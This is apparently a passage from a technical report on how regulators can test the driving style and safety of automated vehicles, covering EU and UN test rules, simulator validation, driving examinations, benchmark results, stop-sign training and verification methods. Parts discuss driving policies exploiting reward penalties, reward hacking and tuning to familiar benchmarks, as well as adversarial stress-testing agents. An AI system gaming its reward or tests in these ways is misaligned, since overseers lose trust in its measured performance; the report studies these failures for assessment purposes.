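| 17 m | 1.0 s | 10.8 m/s² |

Almost any working system can pass at 50 metres. At 17 metres, the car would need to brake harder than a good car can on a dry road. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it has already slowed to about 46 km/h because someone is standing at the kerb. The longer distances therefore test the car's reactions, while the shortest tests the anticipation required by the EU's general duties. The regulation lets testers take guidance from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but an authority that wants to test anticipation has to include short distances itself.

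When a pedestrian is hidden from view, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by 20 km/h, but the regulation does not define the starting speed for this reduction. If the starting speed is the car's speed when the pedestrian appears, a car travelling at 50 km/h is allowed to hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h, while a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h as a precaution must slow to 10 km/h or less before impact. A cap on the impact speed itself would avoid penalising the car that slowed early.

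Even a simple scenario produces many runs. Six car speeds, three walking speeds, two directions, three kinds of lighting, an adult and a child dummy, and four starting distances give 864 combinations. At ten minutes each, they would take 144 hours on a track. The authority therefore selects combinations that give sufficient coverage, and the maker has to show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions.

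### What the EU's physical tests reveal about style

The EU regulation lists a minimum set of physical tests, which the authority must conduct or witness. Most concern collisions, but some also reveal how boldly or timidly a car drives:

- In a lane-change test, an equally fast vehicle follows in the next lane and leaves no room to move over. A car that moves over anyway is too bold.
- In another, the car has to merge into an occupied lane, which shows what gap it accepts.
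- A vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. A car that follows too closely will hit it.
- The car meets a harmless object, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, and must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for it. This guards against needless emergency stops.

The tests must also confirm that the ADS does not disrupt traffic, for example by repeatedly stopping in its lane, and that it behaves predictably. It must cooperate and anticipate reasonably when it merges in dense traffic or drives near pedestrians and cyclists. These criteria match what most people mean by good driving style, but none is quantified. An authority could add a number, such as the braking figure of 3 m/s² that the EU already uses for turns and crossings.

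For automated valet parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment leaves the pass and fail criteria to the authority. Testers place an object behind a bend or just after a ramp, and the car has to stop before reaching it. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that fails to detect small children could be tested with a larger dummy, unless the authority insists on a child-sized one.

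### Five kinds of evidence in the UN assessment

The UN regulations combine simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and data from vehicles in use. GlobalAutoRegs calls the testing part "multi-pillar validation". Each kind of evidence can show something different about driving style.

| Evidence | What it can show about style | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the maker sets limits on style and checks each version against them | The auditor does not see the car drive |
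| Simulation | The spread of gaps, speeds and imposed braking over thousands of runs | Simulated road users may not behave like real ones |
| Track tests | Exact gaps and braking in repeatable situations | Few runs, and dummies do not negotiate |
| Road tests | How the car deals with people who follow no script | Nobody can repeat the same traffic |
| Data from vehicles in use | Style over millions of kilometres | They arrive only after approval |

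A road test is the most natural way to observe driving style, but a short one is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a test drive includes 20 merges. If the car forces another driver to brake hard in one merge out of 20 on average, the examiner has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so in one merge out of 100, the chance falls to 18%.

The different kinds of evidence are more useful if the authority measures the same quantities in each. If a car keeps a median headway of 2.0 seconds in simulation but 1.4 seconds on comparable public roads, either the simulator is inaccurate or the tests represent different traffic. The maker should have to explain the difference before relying on any simulated result about following distance.

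UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers confirmatory testing and the credibility of simulations. Confirmatory tests are especially valuable for checking driving style because an authority can choose situations that the maker left out of its own evidence.

### When to trust a simulator

The UN forum began work on detailed simulator rules well before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2024 proposal to turn earlier guidelines on virtual testing into provisions for the regulations. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft requires makers to show that track and road tests are credible, as well as simulations. Physical tests can mislead as much as bad simulations, for example when a foam dummy reflects radar poorly.

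Under the EU's rules, the assessment of a simulator covers what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle maker has to check the code, document the data behind each model, compare simulated results with physical tests and justify the remaining differences. It must also keep every version of the simulator whose results it uses for approval. If a model contains random elements, the maker must be able to repeat a run exactly, so that an inspector can examine a failure again.

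At the end of the assessment, the authority should define the range of uses for which it accepts the simulator. Suppose a maker stages 30 emergency stops both on a track and in simulation. On average, the real car stops 0.2 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one, and the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A simulated stop 3 metres short of the dummy is then good evidence that the real car would stop in time. But when the simulated car stops only 0.5 metres short, the real car would hit the dummy in about 23% of cases if the differences follow a normal distribution, so the authority should repeat those close cases on a track.

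A simulator used to test aggressiveness needs realistic drivers as well as accurate braking distances, because the results depend on how those drivers respond to the car. A maker should compare the simulated drivers' reaction times, braking and willingness to give way with recordings of real traffic. An end-to-end model chooses its path from camera images, and it may respond differently to artificial ones. To check this, an engineer can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and compare the paths the model plans from the real and the artificial images.

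EU law does not let simulation replace the physical tests on its minimum list. This is a sensible safeguard, because nobody can compare a simulator with reality in every situation a manufacturer wants to use it for.

### Which details a scenario should keep

A scenario described by three or four parameters leaves out most of what happened in any real event. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) examines the three scenario types in UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping and finds that the right choice of parameters depends on the system under test.

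The researchers started with drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. From these they selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked at more than 2 m/s². In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one in front of it. None of the recorded events came close to a crash, so the researchers made them harder by starting a simulated driver at ten different headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds.

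They ran every event with the other vehicles' recorded movements, then again with several simplified versions of those movements. Four reference drivers took part: the regulation's simple time-to-collision threshold, the Japanese competent-and-careful driver, the RSS model and the Fuzzy Safety Model. With the recorded movements, they collided in these shares of runs:

| Reference driver | Cut-in | Cut-out | Vehicle ahead brakes |
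|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's threshold | 9.6% | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| Japanese model | 14.9% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| RSS | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first two drivers did badly behind a braking vehicle because they ignored its deceleration and started braking too late. De Gelder and Op den Camp counted a run as a failure if the driver collided, if the time to collision (TTC) fell below one second, or if the driver came close to needing all the available braking.

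They then checked whether each simplified version produced the same failures as the recorded movements. They measured this with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a version misses failures or produces false ones.

When the vehicle ahead braked, the regulation's own parameters, which are that vehicle's initial speed, final speed and average deceleration, generally did poorly and missed many failures. An average can hide a dangerous moment of hard braking. If a vehicle loses 10 metres per second over three seconds by braking at 6 m/s² for the first second and 2 m/s² for the next two, the gap behind it shrinks by 4 metres more than if it had braked evenly. Five parameters that de Gelder and Op den Camp derived statistically from the recorded speed curves gave the best results in every case.

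For cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration improved the match. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually caused false failures because the driver behind had less time to react, but it did little harm when the researchers judged the threshold driver by time to collision or by the braking needed, since that driver was mainly sensitive to acceleration.

The drivers' results differed most for cut-outs. Only versions that included acceleration worked well for the threshold driver and the Japanese model. For RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model, a version with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change missed nearly all the failures. A simplification can therefore be adequate for testing one system and useless for testing another.

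A high F1 score can also mean very little. For the threshold driver behind a braking vehicle, all the simplified versions scored 1 under two of the three criteria. But that driver failed 4,819 of the 4,820 runs, so almost any version would have matched that result.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending Regulation No. 157 to require justification for the parameters chosen for each system, scenario and criterion. The EU's 2022 regulation already partly does this by requiring makers to support the assumptions behind their concrete runs with evidence, such as traffic recordings and accident research. An authority could also ask for evidence about the details that makers left out of those runs.

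The study did not include learned policies, for which the problem is probably worse. A network may respond to brake lights, the type of vehicle or spray from a wet road, none of which are among the parameters. Retraining may also change which details matter. Adding a parameter for every possibility is impractical, because with ten values each, three parameters require 1,000 runs and five require 100,000. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest replaying some recorded events unchanged alongside the simplified ones, which would show when a simplification no longer works.

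### Putting software through a driving test

Driving examiners already judge whether a person drives too boldly or too timidly. British proposals for assessing automated vehicles adapt competencies from the ordinary driving test, in which examiners mark faults such as following too closely, passing obstructions without enough clearance and misjudging a turn across oncoming traffic. Undue hesitation is also a fault, so a candidate cannot pass just by waiting for the road to empty. A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones.

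The benchmark under consideration in the Netherlands is a driver qualified to enter examiner training. Examiners are familiar with this standard because they had to reach it themselves. In *Towards Autonomous Driving*, Vroegop (2024), an adviser at the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes recognisable and predictable behaviour as essential. An examiner can judge whether a vehicle behaves this way much as any other road user would.

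The Dutch news site Pitane Blue describes a plan by RDW, the driving-test agency CBR and other partners for a vehicle driving licence. The software first handles virtual traffic situations, then drives on a test track and finally takes a driving test on public roads. The partners intend to start with a simple vehicle on a fixed route of a few kilometres.

An examiner can notice things that common measurements miss. If a car waits six seconds at a side road, a log of its speed does not show whether it let a cyclist pass, was waved on by another driver or failed to move although the road was clear. If it slows beside a bus, an examiner can see that passengers are getting off. An engineer can write a measure for any of these cases, but only after someone has thought of that case.

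However, automated cars don't give some of the signs that examiners rely on. A human candidate who checks a mirror before changing lanes shows awareness of the traffic behind, but an examiner can see only the movements of an automated car. If the car changes lanes safely ahead of a cyclist, it may have detected the cyclist, or the cyclist may have happened to be far enough away. The examiner therefore needs a display or recording of what the car detected, and even that doesn't prove that the policy used the information.

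Regulators could also adapt part of the Dutch theory test. Candidates look at photographs taken from a driver's position and choose whether to brake, release the accelerator or maintain speed, according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. CBR has also been developing a version with moving images. An authority could run a driving policy on similar clips and check whether its planned speed falls before the hazard becomes an emergency. It could test anticipation this way in hundreds of scenes a day.

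### How much one examination can establish

The Dutch practical test takes about 35 minutes, according to SWOV. That is enough to see how a car usually pulls out, follows and gives way, but not to find its occasional serious faults. An ADS that makes a serious fault once every ten hours on average would get through about 94% of 35-minute tests without one. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 1,000 serious faults a day.

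A short driving test works better for people than for learned policies because a person who drives well at ordinary junctions can usually work out what to do at an unusual one. Driving well at ordinary junctions is much weaker evidence about a learned policy, which may handle hundreds of them well and then misread a row of traffic cones.

Examiners may also disagree about the same drive. Suppose two examiners watch 100 recordings, each passes 80, and they agree on 80 of them. Two people who each passed 80% at random would agree on 68 on average, so the examiners agreed on only 12 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. An authority can measure agreement by having several examiners mark the same recordings independently, without knowing which software version was driving. It can also repeat staged parts of the examination on a track, because two drives on a public road never meet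 the same traffic.

Measurements can support the examiner's judgement. Driessen, Picco and colleagues interviewed examiners about using sensor data in tests of human drivers (*Driving examiners’ views on data-driven assessment of test candidates*). In a test of an automated car, the data could settle factual questions, such as whether the car left 1.2 or 1.8 metres beside a cyclist, and the examiner could judge whether that distance was appropriate.

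The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) proposes a method for turning such judgements into measurements. The method starts from social expectations of driving, defines the range of each measured quantity that corresponds to a competent human driver, and reports where a human or artificial driver needs to improve. TNO also suggests using these models of competent driving to select training data. But if a manufacturer selects training data using the same ranges that the authority uses in its examination, the policy may learn to stay within those ranges without being competent in situations they don't cover.

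### Safe2Drive and the problem of familiar tests

Developers compare designs by their scores on published tests and keep the ones that do best, so a policy can become fitted to a test even if nobody trains it on the exact scenarios. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examined how two end-to-end models handled common hazards outside an established benchmark.

The Bench2Drive benchmark runs on the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score depends on how much of a route the car completes and which violations it commits. Sahu and colleagues added 100 scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians who cross unexpectedly and 15 with hidden pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. They tested the publicly available versions of LEAD, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, and SimLingo, which uses only cameras, without retraining either.

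| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score on Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score on the added scenarios | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Success rate on Bench2Drive | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Success rate on the added scenarios | 37% | 48% |
| Added scenarios with a collision | 43% | 45% |

LEAD's advantage of almost ten points disappeared. In one scenario, a child ran into the road on a stormy night. LEAD's cameras showed the child 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo's cameras showed the child 0.65 seconds before impact, and the car also failed to brake steadily, hitting the child at 35.9 km/h. Both models also ran red lights in clear daylight, so poor visibility does not explain all their failures.

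The drop is strong evidence that a high benchmark score does not carry over to other common hazards. It is weaker evidence of tuning to the benchmark, because the new scenarios may be harder. Results for a human driver or a hand-written planner would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Sahu and colleagues report none. Unfamiliar maps are an unlikely cause, since the models had trained on the simulated towns. A direct check for tuning would keep the original scenarios but change small details, such as where a pedestrian starts walking. If the score fell sharply even though the new runs were no harder, the model would probably be relying on details of the original scenarios.

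Sahu and colleagues also propose a SafeDriving Score, on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. It multiplies the driving score by 0.8 for each collision in which the car didn't slow down first, and by 0.5 for hitting roadworks equipment such as a cone. It also penalises drifting from the correct path. Together these penalties lower LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88. Most of the remaining drop comes from multiplying the result by the share of short driving segments in which acceleration, jerk and turning all stayed within comfortable limits, which was 0.321 for LEAD. Jerky driving therefore affects the final score far more than the added safety penalties do, and a car could lose points for braking hard to save a child, so an authority should report safety and comfort separately.

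### Hidden scenarios and traffic that reacts

An authority can make tuning less rewarding by publishing the ranges for a test but keeping the exact values secret until the day of the test. The EU regulation already lets the authority choose the combinations, although it doesn't require secrecy. If the authority drew 30 of the 864 pedestrian runs at random, a policy that fails 10% of the 864 would have about a 96% chance of failing at least one of the 30. A policy that fails 1% would have only a 26% chance, so finding rarer failures takes a deliberate search, which the next section covers. The authority should draw new values for each approval, because its test report has to record the ones it used.

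Tests need to vary the weather and lighting as well as the distances and speeds. In Safe2Drive, SimLingo hit fixed objects on 18% of routes in clear daylight but 48% on stormy nights. LEAD hit them slightly less often on stormy nights than by day, but it was most likely to get stuck in fog at dusk.

Random values cannot reveal a weakness in a kind of situation that the test leaves out. A policy could pass every pedestrian run and still drive into roadworks. Under the EU regulation, an authority may request additional scenarios within the vehicle's ODD, so it can hold back a few whole situations as well as the values. This is fair only if the ODD description makes clear whether it covers features such as roadworks, temporary signs and police officers directing traffic.

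Tests of aggressiveness also need other road users who react, which closed-loop simulation provides. In open-loop simulation, as the EU regulation defines it, the surroundings do not respond to the car, for example because the simulator replays recorded traffic. The left turn from the earlier sections lasts four seconds. If the oncoming car is 50 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h when the turn begins, then in replayed traffic it reaches the crossing point after 3.6 seconds and hits the turning car. A simulated driver who reacts after one second can avoid the crash by braking at only 1.2 m/s². One who looks at a phone for three seconds would need to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

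The same turn can count as a crash, an ordinary interaction or a serious risk, depending on how the simulated driver reacts. Replayed traffic exaggerates the danger of assertive driving because the recorded cars never give way to the vehicle being tested. Traffic that always reacts promptly hides the danger, and a policy trained in such a simulator can learn to rely on those prompt reactions. An authority should repeat the turn with a range of reaction times and braking behaviour taken from real drivers, including inattentive ones, and record how hard each simulated driver had to brake as well as whether the cars collided.

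## Evidence that a learned policy meets a requirement

Scenario tests and driving examinations show what a car did in the situations that a tester chose or happened to meet. An inspector can't tell from a learned policy's parameters whether the car will behave the same way in other situations, so the maker has to argue from other evidence, such as the training data, statistics from many runs and any separate software that checks the policy's decisions. Even a simple requirement, such as coming to a full stop at every stop sign, needs several of these kinds of evidence.

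### What recorded drivers teach a car about stop signs

Checking by computer whether a car made a full stop requires a definition of one. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a car as stopped if it moves less than 5 centimetres in each of two consecutive half-seconds. Its front bumper may be at most 30 centimetres past the line, and the car may stop at most 5 metres short of where a model driver would. A car that halts 20 metres early and then rolls over the line therefore fails.

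Many human drivers would fail too, especially when nobody is coming. Suppose a maker has recorded 10,000 approaches to stop signs, with these invented results:

| | Full stops | Rolls through at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Cross traffic present | 4,500 | 500 |
| Junction empty | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The behaviour a policy learns from these recordings depends on how training measures error. If training minimises the squared error in speed, the policy learns the average, which is 0.5 km/h with cross traffic and 3.5 km/h at an empty junction, so it never stops fully. If training minimises the absolute error, the policy learns the median, so it stops for cross traffic and rolls through empty junctions at 5 km/h. A policy that picks at random among the recorded behaviours stops 90% of the time with cross traffic and 30% of the time at empty junctions. An engineer could switch between these outcomes by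 changing one line of the training code, without considering the effect at stop signs.

*Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a rolling stop can score well on the usual accuracy measure, which is average distance from the recorded path. Suppose the recorded driver stands at the line for one second. A policy that rolls on at 1 metre per second is off by an average of half a metre during that second, while one that stops completely but 1.5 metres early is off by 1.5 metres. The paper instead measures how often the car rolls through, how often it stops when it should, and whether it then sets off again.

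If the maker deletes all 4,000 rolling approaches, every remaining stop-sign example shows a full stop. But three quarters of those examples now include cross traffic, compared with half before, and only 1,500 show a driver stopping at an empty junction. The recordings also contain many empty junctions without a stop sign, where drivers rightly carried on. A network trained on so few stops at empty junctions may confuse junctions that have a stop sign with those that don't when a sign is faded or partly hidden. To reduce this risk, the maker can give the 1,500 examples more weight in training, or replace the rolling approaches with corrected versions.

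In reinforcement learning, the maker can add a penalty for rolling through the junction without stopping. The junction reward described in the first section takes away 5 points per second, so a full stop that takes three seconds loses 15 points. Rolling through therefore scores better than stopping if the penalty is 10 points, but worse if it is 50. However, if the training software detects only one roll in four, the 50-point penalty averages 12.5 points per roll, and rolling through scores better again. An inspector therefore needs to check both the size of the penalty and how the software detects violations.

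### Teaching two models to stop

Luo and colleagues used corrected examples. They built virtual copies of real junctions from recorded drives, added stop signs and cross traffic where needed, and wrote a rule-based driver to demonstrate the right behaviour. This driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops half a metre before the line. It waits two seconds if the junction is empty, or until the last crossing vehicle has passed if it isn't. Where the human driver had stopped fully for a real sign, the researchers used the recorded drive instead.

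They trained two publicly available models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which combine image and language processing with path planning. After each of four rounds, they generated more examples of the situations in which the model still failed. The final test used junctions that had played no part in training:

| | AutoVLA before | AutoVLA after | ReCogDrive before | ReCogDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
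| Stops before the line | 10.0% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Keeps waiting for cross traffic | 46.1% | 98.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Planned path hits cross traffic | 10.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Brakes needlessly when the sign is for the other road | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The training clearly worked, but neither model meets a requirement to stop at every sign. ReCogDrive learned to stop, but in about 41% of checks it would still have moved off while cross traffic was passing. A manufacturer that reported only the first row would leave out this failure.

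The test also covers only two junctions with a stop sign facing the car, which the researchers count as ten independent approaches. ReCogDrive scored 65.9% after the second round, 45.7% after the third and 66.7% after the fourth. The researchers kept a new version only if it did better on a separate set of development junctions, so the third version presumably improved there while getting much worse on the final test.

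A larger gap is that neither model drove up to a stop sign. The researchers placed each model at points along the rule-based driver's path and examined what it planned to do next. They scored the stop from a point 1.5 seconds before the rule-based driver came to rest, when a car braking at 2.5 m/s² has already slowed to 13.5 km/h. Such a test can't show whether either model would have slowed to that speed by itself.

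The same study shows that judging a model by its plans alone can be misleading. In a second task, where a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle, training raised AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans from 26% to 58%. But in simulated driving, the trained model hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before training. Further training on the model's own driving cut this to 12%. Luo and colleagues report no such driving test for stop signs, so there is no proof that either model would stop in practice. A benchmark such as *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests compliance with traffic signs while the policy drives, is closer to what an authority needs.

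A car may also comply with a road sign or marking without responding to it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a policy whose reward did not mention yielding at stop lines. The test used 63 scenarios in which one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, and ran each with the line visible and then hidden from the policy. Hiding the line changed whether the policy yielded in only one scenario, where it yielded with the line hidden but not with it visible. The policy was apparently responding to the other vehicle or the road layout, so its behaviour with cross traffic is weak evidence of what it would do at an empty junction. An authority can run the same check on any car by covering a sign on a test track.

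### Requirements on the data

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, list four properties that training data should have. At stop signs, they would mean:

- **Relevance:** the images come from the same kind of camera, in the same position, as on the car.
- **Accuracy:** a drive labelled as a full stop really contains one.
- **Balance:** empty junctions are not heavily outnumbered by busy ones.
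- **Completeness:** the data include signs at night, in rain and behind branches.

The relevance of a recording also depends on what the human driver could see. *IGDrivSim* (2024) studied simulated cars that observe a scene differently from the people they imitate, and found that human demonstrations alone did not teach them to drive well. For example, a driver at a stop line may lean forward, see past a hedge and pull out. A car whose cameras can't see past the hedge would learn from this recording to pull out without seeing whether the road is clear.

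Training data also need examples in which the right response is to keep driving. Luo and colleagues paired every pedestrian scene with an identical scene without the pedestrian. When they left the pedestrian-free scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, its share of collision-free plans rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress in those scenes fell from 67% to 22%. The model had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there, which could also happen if a regulator asked only for more examples of dangerous situations.

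Under the UK government's tenth draft principle, human comparison data should represent local drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. The government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

This principle is hard to apply to stop signs. If drivers roll through 40% of the time, as in the invented recordings, and each decision is independent, only about one driver in 27,000 would stop fully at 20 signs in a row. Excluding every driver who ever breaks a rule would leave almost no data, so the authority will have to let makers exclude individual manoeuvres instead. But once makers exclude every rolling stop, only full stops remain, and the human benchmark becomes a full stop 100% of the time. The recordings then add nothing to the legal rule about stopping, although they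 can still show how long careful drivers wait and what gap they accept when they pull out.

The principle does not expressly cover training data, but an authority can ask how the maker selected the data, because the answer helps it decide where to test. For example, if nearly all the stop-sign recordings come from busy junctions, the authority should test at empty ones.

### Carrying a requirement through training

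AMLAS-RL, the method that Imrie and colleagues propose, is an adaptation for reinforcement learning of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an existing method for building safety arguments. It has six stages, each of which ends with a written argument and its evidence. For the stop-sign requirement, they would run roughly as follows:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers derive the requirement from the hazards and the places where the car will drive, without assuming any particular technology.
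2. **Safety requirements.** They turn it into something the learned component can satisfy, such as a full stop in at least 99.9% of approaches. They also note where it conflicts with the component's main goal, since stopping costs time.
3. **Data management.** Because a reinforcement learner generates its own data by driving, this stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
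4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train one or more policies and log their decisions.
5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its plan, concentrating on situations in which the policy might fail.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy in the complete vehicle and log the sequence of events before each failure.

If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The verification team also looks for reward hacking, where a policy scores well under its reward but behaves in unintended ways. For instance, a reward for standing still near a stop sign could teach a car to stop there repeatedly.

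Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones.

| | Developers' 1,000 tests | 500 random tests | 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in hazardous zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
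| Hits the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle seemed to meet all three requirements until the verification team started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the third stage. The example is good evidence for keeping part of the testing secret and aiming that part at likely weaknesses.

An assessor should still question the results in the first two columns. The second requirement limits the time in hazardous zones on each mission, but the team reports only an average, and many missions could exceed 20 even though the average is 15.5. The 60% requirement is also unproved, because the margin of error with 1,000 tests is about 3 percentage points. The vehicle would have had to succeed in about 62.5% of the tests to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate exceeds 60%.

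The formulas need checking too. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative number after a collision, so crashing would increase the vehicle's reward. The formal properties swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. These are presumably printing errors, since the trained vehicle avoids obstacles, but the same mistakes in a manufacturer's code could invalidate a proof without anyone noticing.

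### Behaviour or architecture

AMLAS-RL starts from a requirement that does not mention the technology, and Nolte and colleagues argue that all safety work on automated driving should start this way. Engineers first ask which behaviour would be hazardous in a situation, such as passing parked vehicles too fast to stop for someone who steps out. They ask this regardless of whether the cause would be a broken sensor, a poor specification or a badly trained network. They then analyse each possible cause, which can lead to requirements on the data. In this example, the engineers realise that their description of the surroundings left out hidden areas, so they require training data with those areas labelled.

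Nolte and colleagues' main reason is that much of the uncertainty people blame on AI comes from the open road, where no developer can foresee every situation. A hand-written planner whose programmers forgot about hidden pedestrians is just as dangerous as a network trained without examples of them. They also point out that official definitions of AI differ widely. The EU AI Act's definition is so broad that it could include complex rule-based software. A rule that applied only to AI-based cars could therefore lead to long disputes about which cars it covers.

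A claim about behaviour covers more situations than anyone can test, so the maker has to justify applying the test results to untested situations. With hand-written code, a rule that works at 30 and 50 km/h will usually work at 40, and an inspector can read the code to confirm it. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that a network's output can change sharply after a slight change in its input, so the maker of a learned policy needs more tests between those speeds and has to account for the training data. They add that engineers are expected to link the two levels of analysis under ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's specification for AI safety in road vehicles, but that the specification doesn't explain how. It makes sense for regulators to set the same requirement for every car and ask makers that use learned policies for additional evidence.

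### What a proof can cover

Formal verification is the strongest kind of evidence because it covers every input in a range. Take a toy network that calculates braking from the car's speed *v* and its distance *d* to the stop line:

braking = 0.5 + 2 × max(0, *v* − 0.5*d*)

If the speed is between 4 and 5 metres per second and the distance is between 5 and 6 metres, *v* − 0.5*d* is at least 4 − 3 = 1, so the network always brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more. The hardest case, stopping from 5 metres per second within 5 metres, requires 2.5 m/s². The network therefore brakes hard enough for every speed and distance in these ranges, and nobody has to test each combination.

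Verification software applies the same kind of reasoning to much larger networks, but the bounds tend to become looser with each layer, and exact methods soon take too long as networks grow. An end-to-end model also receives millions of pixel values instead of a speed and a distance. No one can write down the range of pixel values that means "a stop sign is in view", so it is hard even to state what the proof should cover. The toy proof has a similar gap, since it assumes the car has measured its distance to the line correctly.

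Another approach is to verify a simplified model of the vehicle. Imrie and colleagues reduced their vehicle's situation to a few variables, such as its remaining energy and its distance from the obstacle. They estimated from 5,000 runs how often one state led to another, then used the program PRISM to calculate the chance of reaching the goal. The result, 60.4%, is exact for the simplified model but is still an estimate for the vehicle itself, because it depends on the same kind of runs as ordinary testing and on whether the simplification left out anything important.

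Guan and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that most published work on end-to-end driving offers better test results rather than formal guarantees, and that formal verification of such large policies is far less developed than benchmarking. They also say that reachability analysis, which calculates every state a car could reach, is hard to scale to policies that rely on perception and interact with other traffic. A maker that claims to have proved its end-to-end model safe should therefore have to state exactly what it proved, for which inputs and under which assumptions.

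### Statistical bounds and searches for failures

Where no proof is possible, a maker can estimate how often the policy fails. The calculation for deaths per hour in the section on risk also works for stop signs. If a policy stops properly in all of *n* independent approaches, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that it stops at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 approaches without a failure. With ten approaches, as in Luo and colleagues' test, even a perfect score would only show that the policy stops at least 74% of the time.

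The approaches must also resemble those on real roads and be independent of one another. A maker that simulates 3,000 approaches to the same junction with slightly different lighting has shown very little about other junctions.

**Importance sampling** reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The estimated failure rate over *n* runs is:

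(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*/*q* over all failed runs

Here *p* is the probability of a run's conditions on real roads and *q* is their probability in the simulation. Suppose branches hide most of the stop sign on one real approach in 1,000. A tester simulates 10,000 approaches and hides the sign in half of them. The policy fails to stop in 500 of the 5,000 runs with a hidden sign and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of *p*/*q* = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 approaches would include about ten hidden signs and perhaps one failure, too few for a useful estimate.

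The estimate is precise only for the failures that the tester expected. A run with a visible sign has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single failure among these runs would have tripled the estimate. Even with no failures in 5,000 of them, the policy could still be failing at up to 6 in 10,000 visible signs, by the same 3/*n* rule. The estimate also depends on *p*. If branches hide three signs in 1,000 instead of one, the true rate is about three times the estimate, so an assessor should ask where the maker got its value for *p*.

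**Adaptive stress testing** searches for failures automatically. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses a learning algorithm to control a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, the algorithm loses points for unlikely choices. If the run ends without a collision, it loses another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore learns to cause the most likely collision it can find. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the driving policy works, so it suits end-to-end models, although Corso and colleagues tested it on a simple hand-written policy.

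The basic version tends to find crashes that the car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle. Corso and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if the car had broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules beforehand. In most of the crashes the algorithm then found, the car had responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run. The basic version also keeps finding the same crashes, so the team gave the algorithm extra points for crashes that differed from earlier ones.

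Xiao and colleagues, whose trained attacker appeared in the section on formulas, go further and target crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. Their attacker worked almost as well against two driving policies it had not trained with. A careful driver would have avoided 88% of the crashes with one policy and 86% with the other. An authority might therefore be able to develop one attacker and use it on several makers' cars.

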